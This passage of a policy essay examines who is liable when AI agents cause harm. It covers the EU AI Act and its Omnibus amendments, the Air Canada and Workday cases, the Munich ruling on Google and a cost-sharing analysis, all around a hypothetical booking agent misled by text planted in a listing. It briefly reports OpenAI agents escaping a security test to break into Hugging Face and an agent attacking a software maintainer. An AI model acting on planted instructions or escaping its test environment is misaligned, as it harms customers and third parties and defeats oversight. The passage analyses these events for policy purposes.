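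Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the recruitment agent rejected every applicant over 50, the employer would have to tell the software company immediately. The software company would have to report to the authority as soon as it found that the agent had caused the incident, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of either company learning of the incident. It would then have to investigate and correct the fault.

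Gardhouse and colleagues expect companies to struggle to establish the causal link, since the model, a tool and the deployer's settings may together cause an agent's harmful action, and different companies hold the relevant data. The Act makes this somewhat easier by accepting a reasonable likelihood of a link and allowing an incomplete first report. But it doesn't specifically require the software company to report what its investigation found, so other firms that use the same model might not learn from the incident.

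### The new dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, applies the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

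The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as well as Articles 14, 25 and 26. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. The delay doesn't affect the duties of model providers, which began in August 2025.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software company launches its recruitment agent in November 2027 and switches it to a new rented model two months later, the agent may rank applicants quite differently even though the company's own code is the same. The Omnibus refers only to significant changes in design, so it is open to argument whether a new model counts as one.

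### Agents that can be used for anything

According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because its intended use is on a list that includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. Some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision.

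The high-risk test depends on a system's intended use, so it is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost any office task. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues' summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* adds advertising to these materials.

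Suppose a company sells an office agent whose terms forbid ranking job applicants, but a video on its website shows a recruiter using the agent to rank them. Under the draft guidelines, the company could not rely on its terms to avoid the classification. Having a person approve each ranking would not avoid it either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. The guidelines would not bind a court, but regulators will probably start from them. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

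Suppose the seller consistently excludes recruitment from the office agent's intended uses, and an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. The employer has changed the agent's purpose, so Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then has to make sure that people can oversee a product it didn't build. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system or by substantially modifying it.

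Article 25 generally requires the original provider to help. This duty predates the Omnibus and appears in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a copy of the earlier text. The Omnibus specified that the help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also made breaches of the duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

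But the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The seller in this example did, so the employer takes on all of a provider's duties and has no right to assistance. That is fair to a seller that can't prevent misuse, and the employer had been warned. The applicants are worse off, because the company that knows most about the agent's failures can keep that knowledge to itself. Sellers also have a second reason to write such an exclusion, because under the draft guidelines it would keep their product out of the high-risk category.

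### Is the booking agent high-risk?

The booking agent is not high-risk, because arranging trips is not on the list of high-risk uses and the agent isn't a safety component. The travel company must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. Data protection law covers any notes about identifiable people. But the AI Act doesn't require the travel company to appoint anyone to watch the agent, read its memory or report the 200 bookings.

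The model provider still has duties, but they address much larger dangers. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how providers of the most advanced models can comply. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code is unlikely to apply to a problem as small as a false note about prepaid hotel rates. Gardhouse and colleagues found little in it about overseeing agents, and no specific measures such as model-level emergency stops.

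The booking agent would probably be classified as high-risk if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness to decide who could pay in instalments, even if its model and memory stayed the same. The travel company would then need someone competent to oversee it from December 2027. That person might concentrate on credit decisions and never open the notes about hotels.

Legislators had a sensible reason to leave most agents off the list. A wasted hotel payment is serious for the customer, but a refund can put it right, and the full set of duties would be expensive for a small firm. However, the list is based on what an agent is for, with little regard for what it can do. An agent with access to thousands of payment cards and mailboxes can therefore be left off, while one that ranks a dozen applicants and cannot act on anything is included.

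### Do the parties have what they need to oversee an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act works well for high-risk agents. The software company has to help recruiters interpret the agent's output and detect its failures, which takes detailed knowledge of the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the disclosures required of model providers are too general for this. The model provider also cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects its model to particular tools and data. More documentation from the provider would not solve this, because some of what the software company needs to know can't be known until the agent is running.

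They also question whether the required controls can work. An automatic off switch responds only to events that a person specified in advance, but an agent may do harm in a way nobody expected. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once it has paid for a non-refundable room. This argument is strongest against automatic switches, because a person can press a stop button when she notices a problem, even if she didn't predict it.

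By one account, companies that supply tools are the hardest part of the problem of many hands. A search or payment service can be essential to an agent without being a model provider, a system provider or a deployer. The Act deals with such companies mainly through the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires. The Omnibus made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines, but the new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only supply a tool. A regulator might therefore be able to fine a system provider for lacking an agreement, but not the search service that refused to sign one.

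Supervision of an agent can also be divided between regulators. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group makes both the agent and its model. If a separate company builds the agent, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigation into the recruitment agent could therefore involve two regulators, each with only part of the information. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. In late 2025, the Office had about 125 staff for all its tasks, while METR, which concentrates on the risks of advanced agents, had 30.

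Still, there is a good case for assigning duties by role. A company can know its role before anything goes wrong, hire people accordingly and show a regulator what they did. Nobody has to reconstruct events to find out who had to appoint an overseer. Roles also tend to place duties on the party that makes the relevant decisions. For example, an employer chooses to let an agent rank applicants and knows what the job requires. Article 25 also prevents a company from keeping a role with lighter duties after it has made a product riskier.

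Legislators could fix much of what Gardhouse and colleagues criticise without giving up roles. They could create a role for tool suppliers, or require model providers to give notice of updates and let system providers test them first. The classification problem is harder to fix. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final Act and the draft guidelines, so the share may be lower now. But a company that can't tell whether its agent is high-risk can't tell whether most of these duties apply to it. Their argument is also based on reading the law, since no regulator has yet enforced the duties for high-risk systems.

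### Banks remain answerable for their suppliers

Financial regulators hold a bank responsible for its work even when it pays another company to do it. The regulator therefore always knows whom to contact about a problem, and the bank can't excuse itself by blaming another company's software. The US regulator applied the same principle when it penalized Capital One.

The rule also gives regulators influence over suppliers they don't supervise. Reed and colleagues write that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to get much the same promises from outsourcing suppliers as DORA does in the EU, including notice of important developments and access for the regulator. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms.

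Data protection authorities have also been unwilling to let an organisation blame its software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

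Holding one party answerable is clear, but it doesn't give that party control over the others. A bank can't retrain a rented model, and it may have few suppliers to choose from. Reed and colleagues object that firms end up answering for risks they can neither understand nor control. They also identify a perverse incentive to monitor less, because a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A regulator can reduce this incentive by punishing firms that monitor too little, as long as it has said in advance how much monitoring it expects.

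Britain has added direct supervision of some suppliers. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated company must assess itself every year, test how it would cope in various scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. The EU's DORA also has a regime for critical technology suppliers. Both regimes aim to keep the financial system working, so they would help much more with a model outage that hit twenty banks than with an agent that gave one bank's customers bad advice.

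### Guidance in Singapore, frontier developers in the United States

Singapore's government published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The guidance recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also covers technical controls and the information and training that users need.

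That advice fits the booking case better than the AI Act does, because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. A non-refundable booking is irreversible, so a travel company that followed the framework would have had reason to ask for approval even if the price was below the customer's payment limit. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no new rule, but firms remain accountable under existing law for what their agents do.

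American states have concentrated on the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that both laws avoid having to classify each system by its use, since the duties depend on who the developer is. However, the laws may not cover risky agents from smaller companies. The travel company would have no duties under either law, and its model provider would have none related to hotel bookings.

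Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

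- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of agents, because it would give a stranger such as Scott Shambaugh someone to pursue. But all three focus on the model's developer. The operator in Shambaugh's case had switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh would first have had to find out which model wrote the attack.

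### Dividing responsibility by four factors

Reed and colleagues propose a different basis for dividing responsibility. The regulated firm that uses an agent would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also hold each supplier to account according to how much it contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent harm. The table applies these factors to the 200 bookings, although hotel booking is not among the regulated activities the paper examines.

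| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Capacity to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model took a seller's advice as fact | Knew that planted text can mislead models | The model | Train and test the model against planted text |
| Travel company | Let text from listings into a shared memory | Could read the note and the customers' requests | Agent software, memory and choice of tools | Separate the memories, review notes, check bookings |
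| Listing service | Published the seller's line | Could read the listing, but not the memory | Its own listings | Screen for text aimed at agents |
| Customers | Set the payment limits | Knew what they wanted, but not what the note contained | Cards and mailboxes | Set lower limits |

Every factor except perhaps contribution points to the travel company, so this case is fairly easy. A case is harder when the factors point to different parties, as they would if a new model version made the agent more likely to follow planted advice. The model provider would have made the change, but only the travel company could have tested it with its own instructions. Reed and colleagues don't say how much weight each factor should carry, so two regulators could apply all four to the same facts and reach different answers.

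The knowledge factor also gives each party a reason not to find things out, because a party that knew less is less responsible. Reed and colleagues themselves warn about this incentive. Judging each party by what it could reasonably have known would avoid the problem. The model provider could then not escape responsibility by skipping its tests, nor could the travel company by leaving the memory unread.

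These weaknesses matter less if regulators use the factors to write duties in advance than if they use them to divide blame afterwards. A regulator could require travel companies to review what enters a shared memory and model providers to publish results of tests with planted text. Each company would then know its duties, as it does under the AI Act, but those duties would reflect what it can see and change. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators start by publishing guidance on the information firms should obtain from suppliers. Suppliers would not have to provide it, but they would find it harder to refuse.

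The paper also proposes that the agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A competent human travel agent would recognise a hotel's praise for its own prepaid rate as advertising, so the booking agent would fail this standard. The standard is useful because other travel agents could testify about what they would have done. It would be less useful for tasks no human does, such as comparing thousands of listings in a minute.

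Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI, funded the research. It would benefit from the proposal that the firm using an agent remains primarily responsible, but it would also face more regulation as a supplier, so the paper doesn't only favor Microsoft's interests.

A regulator that applied the four factors could fine the travel company and order it to review its notes, but a fine would not return anyone's €1,000. The AI Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue for breaches of its duties, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so the 200 customers would have to base their claims on other laws.

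## Who pays when oversight fails?

The 200 customers have lost €200,000 between them, and their chances of recovering it depend on whom they sue. They can sue the travel company for breach of contract if it promised to follow their requests. They have no contract with the model provider or the listing service, so they would need a claim against those companies that doesn't require one. The rules differ between countries, but claimants have to prove much the same things.

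| Route | What a claimant must prove | Main obstacle in the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and this caused her loss | Courts often find no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A product was defective and caused a kind of harm that the law covers, usually without proof of carelessness | The customers lost only money |
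| Responsibility for one's agents | Someone acted on the defendant's behalf, within the role the defendant had given them | Software is not a person who can commit a wrong |
| Joint and several liability | Two or more defendants are liable for the same loss | She must first establish each defendant's liability in another way |

Negligence claims face a serious obstacle when the victim has lost only money. A careless driver who breaks a stranger's leg owes compensation almost everywhere, but for purely financial losses many courts require a special relationship between the two parties, such as the one the plaintiffs alleged they had with the software supplier Accellion.

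### An airline and its chatbot

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Writers on AI liability still cite the case, which concerned a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused. Its actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's reply, excluded requests made after travel.

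Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless in giving it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so led to a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

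The tribunal summarized the airline's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase that *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes to the airline itself. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website.

Air Canada's failure to produce evidence also hurt its case. It relied on contract terms but didn't supply a copy. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure of about C$380 per flight that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. The 200 customers could ask a court to draw similar conclusions if the travel company refused to hand over the history of the shared memory. But none of them could take a screenshot of that memory, as Moffatt had done with the chatbot's answer.

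The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't consider whether a supplier had built the chatbot and should share the cost, since Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. Moffatt didn't need that information to claim against the airline, because the airline had made the promise. The same is true of the customers' claims against the travel company, but the decision gives them little help against the model provider.

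### When a software supplier is the employer's agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The principal has to honour contracts that the agent makes with the principal's authority, and may have to pay for wrongs the agent commits while doing the job. Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, he argues, companies would replace human staff with software and avoid responsibility for mistakes.

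Courts are more likely to reach that result by treating the software's actions as the company's own. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent had authorised its conduct. The travel company could hardly deny that it had authorised its agent to book hotels.

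In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff seeks to hold the supplier liable instead, using agency law. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. US discrimination laws apply to employers. Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, but the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one.

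In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue. She held that a supplier can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. Mobley had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which made it plausible that software had made the decision.

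At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it don't know this, so they aren't discriminating intentionally. If the law didn't cover the supplier, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the supplier plainly intended it. Lin wrote that agency liability exists to close this gap. By covering agents, existing statutes thus solved a small version of the problem of many hands.

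Mobley still has to prove his case. For the age claim, he must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for people over 40, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). He doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the disadvantage. In May 2025, Lin let him invite other applicants over 40 to join, a preliminary step that rests mostly on allegations.

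Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In June 2026, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that claims under California law could proceed, as could a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment history. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

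More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers choose which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that for most of the group there is no evidence that its AI scored them. In their statements, the plaintiffs describe being rejected by or hearing nothing from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

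The comparison between employers would be useful evidence if it gave rejection rates for similar applicants. Similar kinds of outcome in both groups prove little, because most people who apply for hundreds of jobs get some rejections from every kind of employer. Workday's argument about who was scored is stronger, but applicants can rarely see whether software scored them. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant may have to find that out alone.

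The agency theory wouldn't help the 200 customers much. Lin could rely on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, but no such statute makes a model provider liable for a travel company's bookings.

### Google answers for its own summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two local publishers to scams and dubious subscriptions, and that the court found Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. The court granted an interim injunction, as *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains. Google must stop repeating the claims or risk fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Some coverage wrongly implies that Google had to pay damages.

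According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries are in Google's own words, that they contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google told the press that the decision was not final, and the trade magazine Security Management reported that Google would appeal.

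German law generally allows an injunction against a false and damaging statement without proof of carelessness, but damages normally require that proof. The publishers therefore had less to prove than someone seeking damages would.

Google also had nobody else to blame, since it ran the model and the service, and the websites it summarised had not made the false claims. The travel company has a better excuse because the seller's line was in the listing. But its agent saved an advertisement and acted on it as if it were the company's own knowledge, which is closer to writing a summary than to showing a list of links. The court's concern about leaving victims without a remedy also applies to the booking case, since nobody may ever find the seller.

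### California rules out one excuse

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CPI, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. Neither the travel company nor the model provider could defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent chose the rooms on its own.

AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or shift the burden of proof, so a customer must still show a duty, a failure and a loss. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The travel company could blame the listing service for publishing the line, and the model provider could blame the travel company for saving it. The statute therefore doesn't stop companies from blaming each other, though it does address the old habit of blaming the computer, which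 Nissenbaum described.

### Defective products in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive treats software as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every precaution. The same liability applies to a company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

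The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. For software this could be nearly impossible without the developer's records, so Article 9 allows a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

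Suppose a woman buys an agent to organise the files on her laptop, and after an update it deletes her family photos. The Directive covers the destruction of data that she doesn't use for work. She could show the court her empty folders and the date of the update, and ask for the developer's test results. If the developer withheld them, it would have to prove that its agent was not defective.

The right to evidence under Article 9 covers only what the defendant has. If the developer routinely deletes logs after 30 days, a court order in the third month cannot recover them. The claimant also needs another procedure to get the decisive record if it is on the servers of a company she hasn't sued.

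The 200 customers can't use the Directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and a wasted hotel payment is a purely financial loss. They would have to claim under national contract or negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt negligence law for AI, with its own rules on disclosing evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Collecting from several companies

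Suppose the customers sue the travel company and the listing service, and a court finds both liable, assigning 70% of the fault to the travel company and 30% to the listing service. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the full €200,000 from either company. If the travel company pays the full amount, it can claim €60,000 from the listing service through a contribution claim.

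Joint and several liability matters most when one company can't pay. If the listing service is bankrupt, the travel company must pay the missing €60,000. If each company were liable only for its own share, the customers would get only €140,000. The rule thus spares victims from having to divide the blame, much as the early rulings in the Snowflake case did.

Critics object that a company with a small share of the fault may end up paying everyone's share because it is rich. A model provider found 5% at fault could be the only defendant with €200,000. Many US states have restricted joint and several liability for this reason. In California, each defendant can be made to pay all of a victim's financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The EU's Product Liability Directive keeps joint and several liability where two or more companies are liable for the same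 damage, and voids contract terms that would limit what an injured person can claim.

The contract terms between suppliers matter again when one supplier claims a contribution from another. If the travel company pays the customers and then seeks a contribution from the model provider, the liability cap in the two companies' contract may limit how much it recovers.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

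In 2026, the Trump administration argued that existing liability law is a better way to make AI safe than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

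Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a similar case at a Reuters event on 25 September. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson sees human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said companies had described systems acting beyond human control. According to Hennis's account of the event, he added that later reviews of the audit trails showed those systems had been carrying out instructions. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he said businesses cannot abdicate responsibility for the agents they use.

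Ferguson is right that calling software an independent actor shouldn't excuse anyone. But his comparison of software to a tool works best when one person gives the instructions. In the booking case, the customer told the agent to find a quiet hotel, the travel company told it how to search, and the seller told it to prefer prepaid rates. The agent followed all three to some extent. Hennis extends Ferguson's argument to the deploying firm, which decides what tasks and access the agent gets. This test is more useful, but it depends on who set the agent's limits rather than whose instruction the agent followed.

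Ferguson has also been more lenient towards developers. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought the agency was punishing a developer for what other people might do with its tool. As chair, he had the order set aside. But by late September 2026, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

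Several legal scholars doubt that current law covers incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person who did this deliberately could face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that law requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that civil and criminal hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to autonomous agents. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that under current law, an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, and no one would be liable.

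Weil's warning is convincing for criminal law. Civil negligence doesn't require intent, so a victim could argue that the developer failed to secure its test environment. The gap in civil law is narrower. It covers harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, and harm that nobody can trace to an owner. One draft bill in Congress would close part of that gap by making developers liable even if they were careful.

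Three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). A city government's chatbot is like a small pet dog, and an AI system that prioritises emergency patients is like a dangerous dog with a known owner. Systems that nobody controls are like foxes if they are harmless and wolves if they are dangerous, and regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable for the dangerous ones.

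Farrar offers the attack on Hugging Face as one version of a "wolf", an agent with no owner, but those agents had an owner who was easy to find. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, came closer to being ownerless, because for several days nobody admitted to running it. The booking agent clearly has an owner, but its victims face a different difficulty because several companies controlled it.

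### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in his economic analysis of accident law, *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it. If a €4,000 safeguard would prevent a €20,000 loss, a company that must pay for the loss will buy the safeguard without a regulator telling it to.

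Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. When the company alone can prevent the harm, both rules give it a reason to take the right precautions. But under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so victims bear those losses and the company may do too much of a risky activity.

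Finding the cheapest avoider is harder when a precaution works only if another company does its part. Suppose planted text has a 10% chance each year of causing €200,000 of bad bookings, an expected loss of €20,000. The listing service could spend €3,000 a year labelling text written by sellers, and the travel company could spend €4,000 on a filter that keeps labelled text out of its shared memory. Together these measures would cut the risk to 1% and the expected loss to €2,000. Neither works alone, because the filter can only detect labelled text and the labels have no effect on software that ignores them.

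Taking both precautions costs €7,000 and prevents €18,000 of expected losses, so a sensible rule should make both companies act. The next table compares three rules. Each cell gives the travel company's expected yearly cost, then the listing service's.

| Who pays for the loss | Filter and labels | Filter only | Labels only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company alone | €6,000 / €3,000 | €24,000 / €0 | €20,000 / €3,000 | €20,000 / €0 |
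| Both, in equal shares | €5,000 / €4,000 | €14,000 / €10,000 | €10,000 / €13,000 | €10,000 / €10,000 |
| Whoever breached a clear duty of care | €4,000 / €3,000 | €4,000 / €20,000 | €20,000 / €3,000 | €10,000 / €10,000 |

The figures assume that both companies know the risks, consider only expected cost and choose separately. They also assume that every customer claims and recovers in full, that lawsuits cost nothing and that courts can tell who took care. Under the duty of care, a company pays the whole loss if it alone was careless, and the two companies split the loss if both were.

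If the travel company alone is liable, the listing service saves €3,000 by leaving out the labels. The travel company then has no use for a filter, so neither company takes precautions and the full €20,000 risk remains. Making the listing service alone liable would fail in the same way, even though its precaution costs less.

The rule could still work if the travel company contracted with the listing service to add the labels. The labels would cut the travel company's yearly cost from €20,000 to €6,000, so it could pay up to €14,000 for labels that cost €3,000. Calabresi suggested that a loss might go to whoever can most easily pay others to change. The travel company is a good candidate because it already has a contract with the listing service. But if ten travel companies use the same listings, each may wait for another to pay for the labels.

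Equal shares allow two stable outcomes. If both companies take care, neither can save money by stopping, since its cost would rise to €10,000. If neither takes care, neither can save money by starting alone, since the travel company would pay €14,000 if it did so and the listing service would pay €13,000. Both would be better off if both took care, but each needs some assurance that the other will.

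A clear duty of care removes that uncertainty. The travel company pays €4,000 if it installs the filter and at least €10,000 if it doesn't. The listing service pays €3,000 if it provides labels and at least €10,000 if it doesn't. Each therefore saves money by taking care, whatever the other does. But if both meet their duty, neither is liable for the remaining risk, and customers bear an expected loss of €2,000 a year.

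The duty has to be clear because the usual test of negligence doesn't settle this case. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. A €4,000 filter prevents €18,000 of losses if there are labels and nothing if there aren't, so leaving it out is negligent only if the court assumes there will be labels. A legislator or regulator could settle the question in advance by telling each company to act as if the other will do its job.

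For the duty of care to work, courts must also reject one argument about causation. If both companies neglect their precautions, each can truthfully say that its own would have made no difference. In an example familiar to lawyers, a rental firm fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses them, so neither repairing the brakes nor pressing them would alone have prevented the accident. If a court accepted this excuse from both companies, neither would pay anything, and mutual neglect would be stable again.

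The assumption that all the customers will sue is the least realistic, since each has only €1,000 at stake. If claims covered only a quarter of the losses, a company that was careless alone would expect to pay €5,000, and two careless companies would expect to pay €2,500 each. A company would then save money by being careful only if it expected the other to be careful too. If claims covered only 15% of the losses, the travel company would expect to pay at most €3,000, so it would never buy the €4,000 filter. Rules that let customers sue together can therefore affect whether anyone installs the filter.

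Combining two of the rules would also protect the customers from the remaining risk. Suppose the travel company must always compensate them, but can recover all of the money from the listing service if only the labels were missing, or half if the filter was missing too. Taking care is still cheaper for both companies in every case. When both take care, the travel company pays €6,000 a year, including the €2,000 that the customers would otherwise lose. If it makes 10,000 bookings a year, covering that €2,000 would add 20 cents to the price of each.

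## Can technical design show who was in charge of what?

A rule that makes the careless company pay works only if a court can find out which company was careless. In the booking case, the travel company is the most likely defendant, and it holds most of the evidence. Engineers have proposed four kinds of evidence that rely less on one party's word.

| Technique | What it proves | Who can check it | Who must cooperate |
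|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A request came from a particular registered agent | The business that receives the request | Whoever issues identifiers, and the firm that runs the agent |
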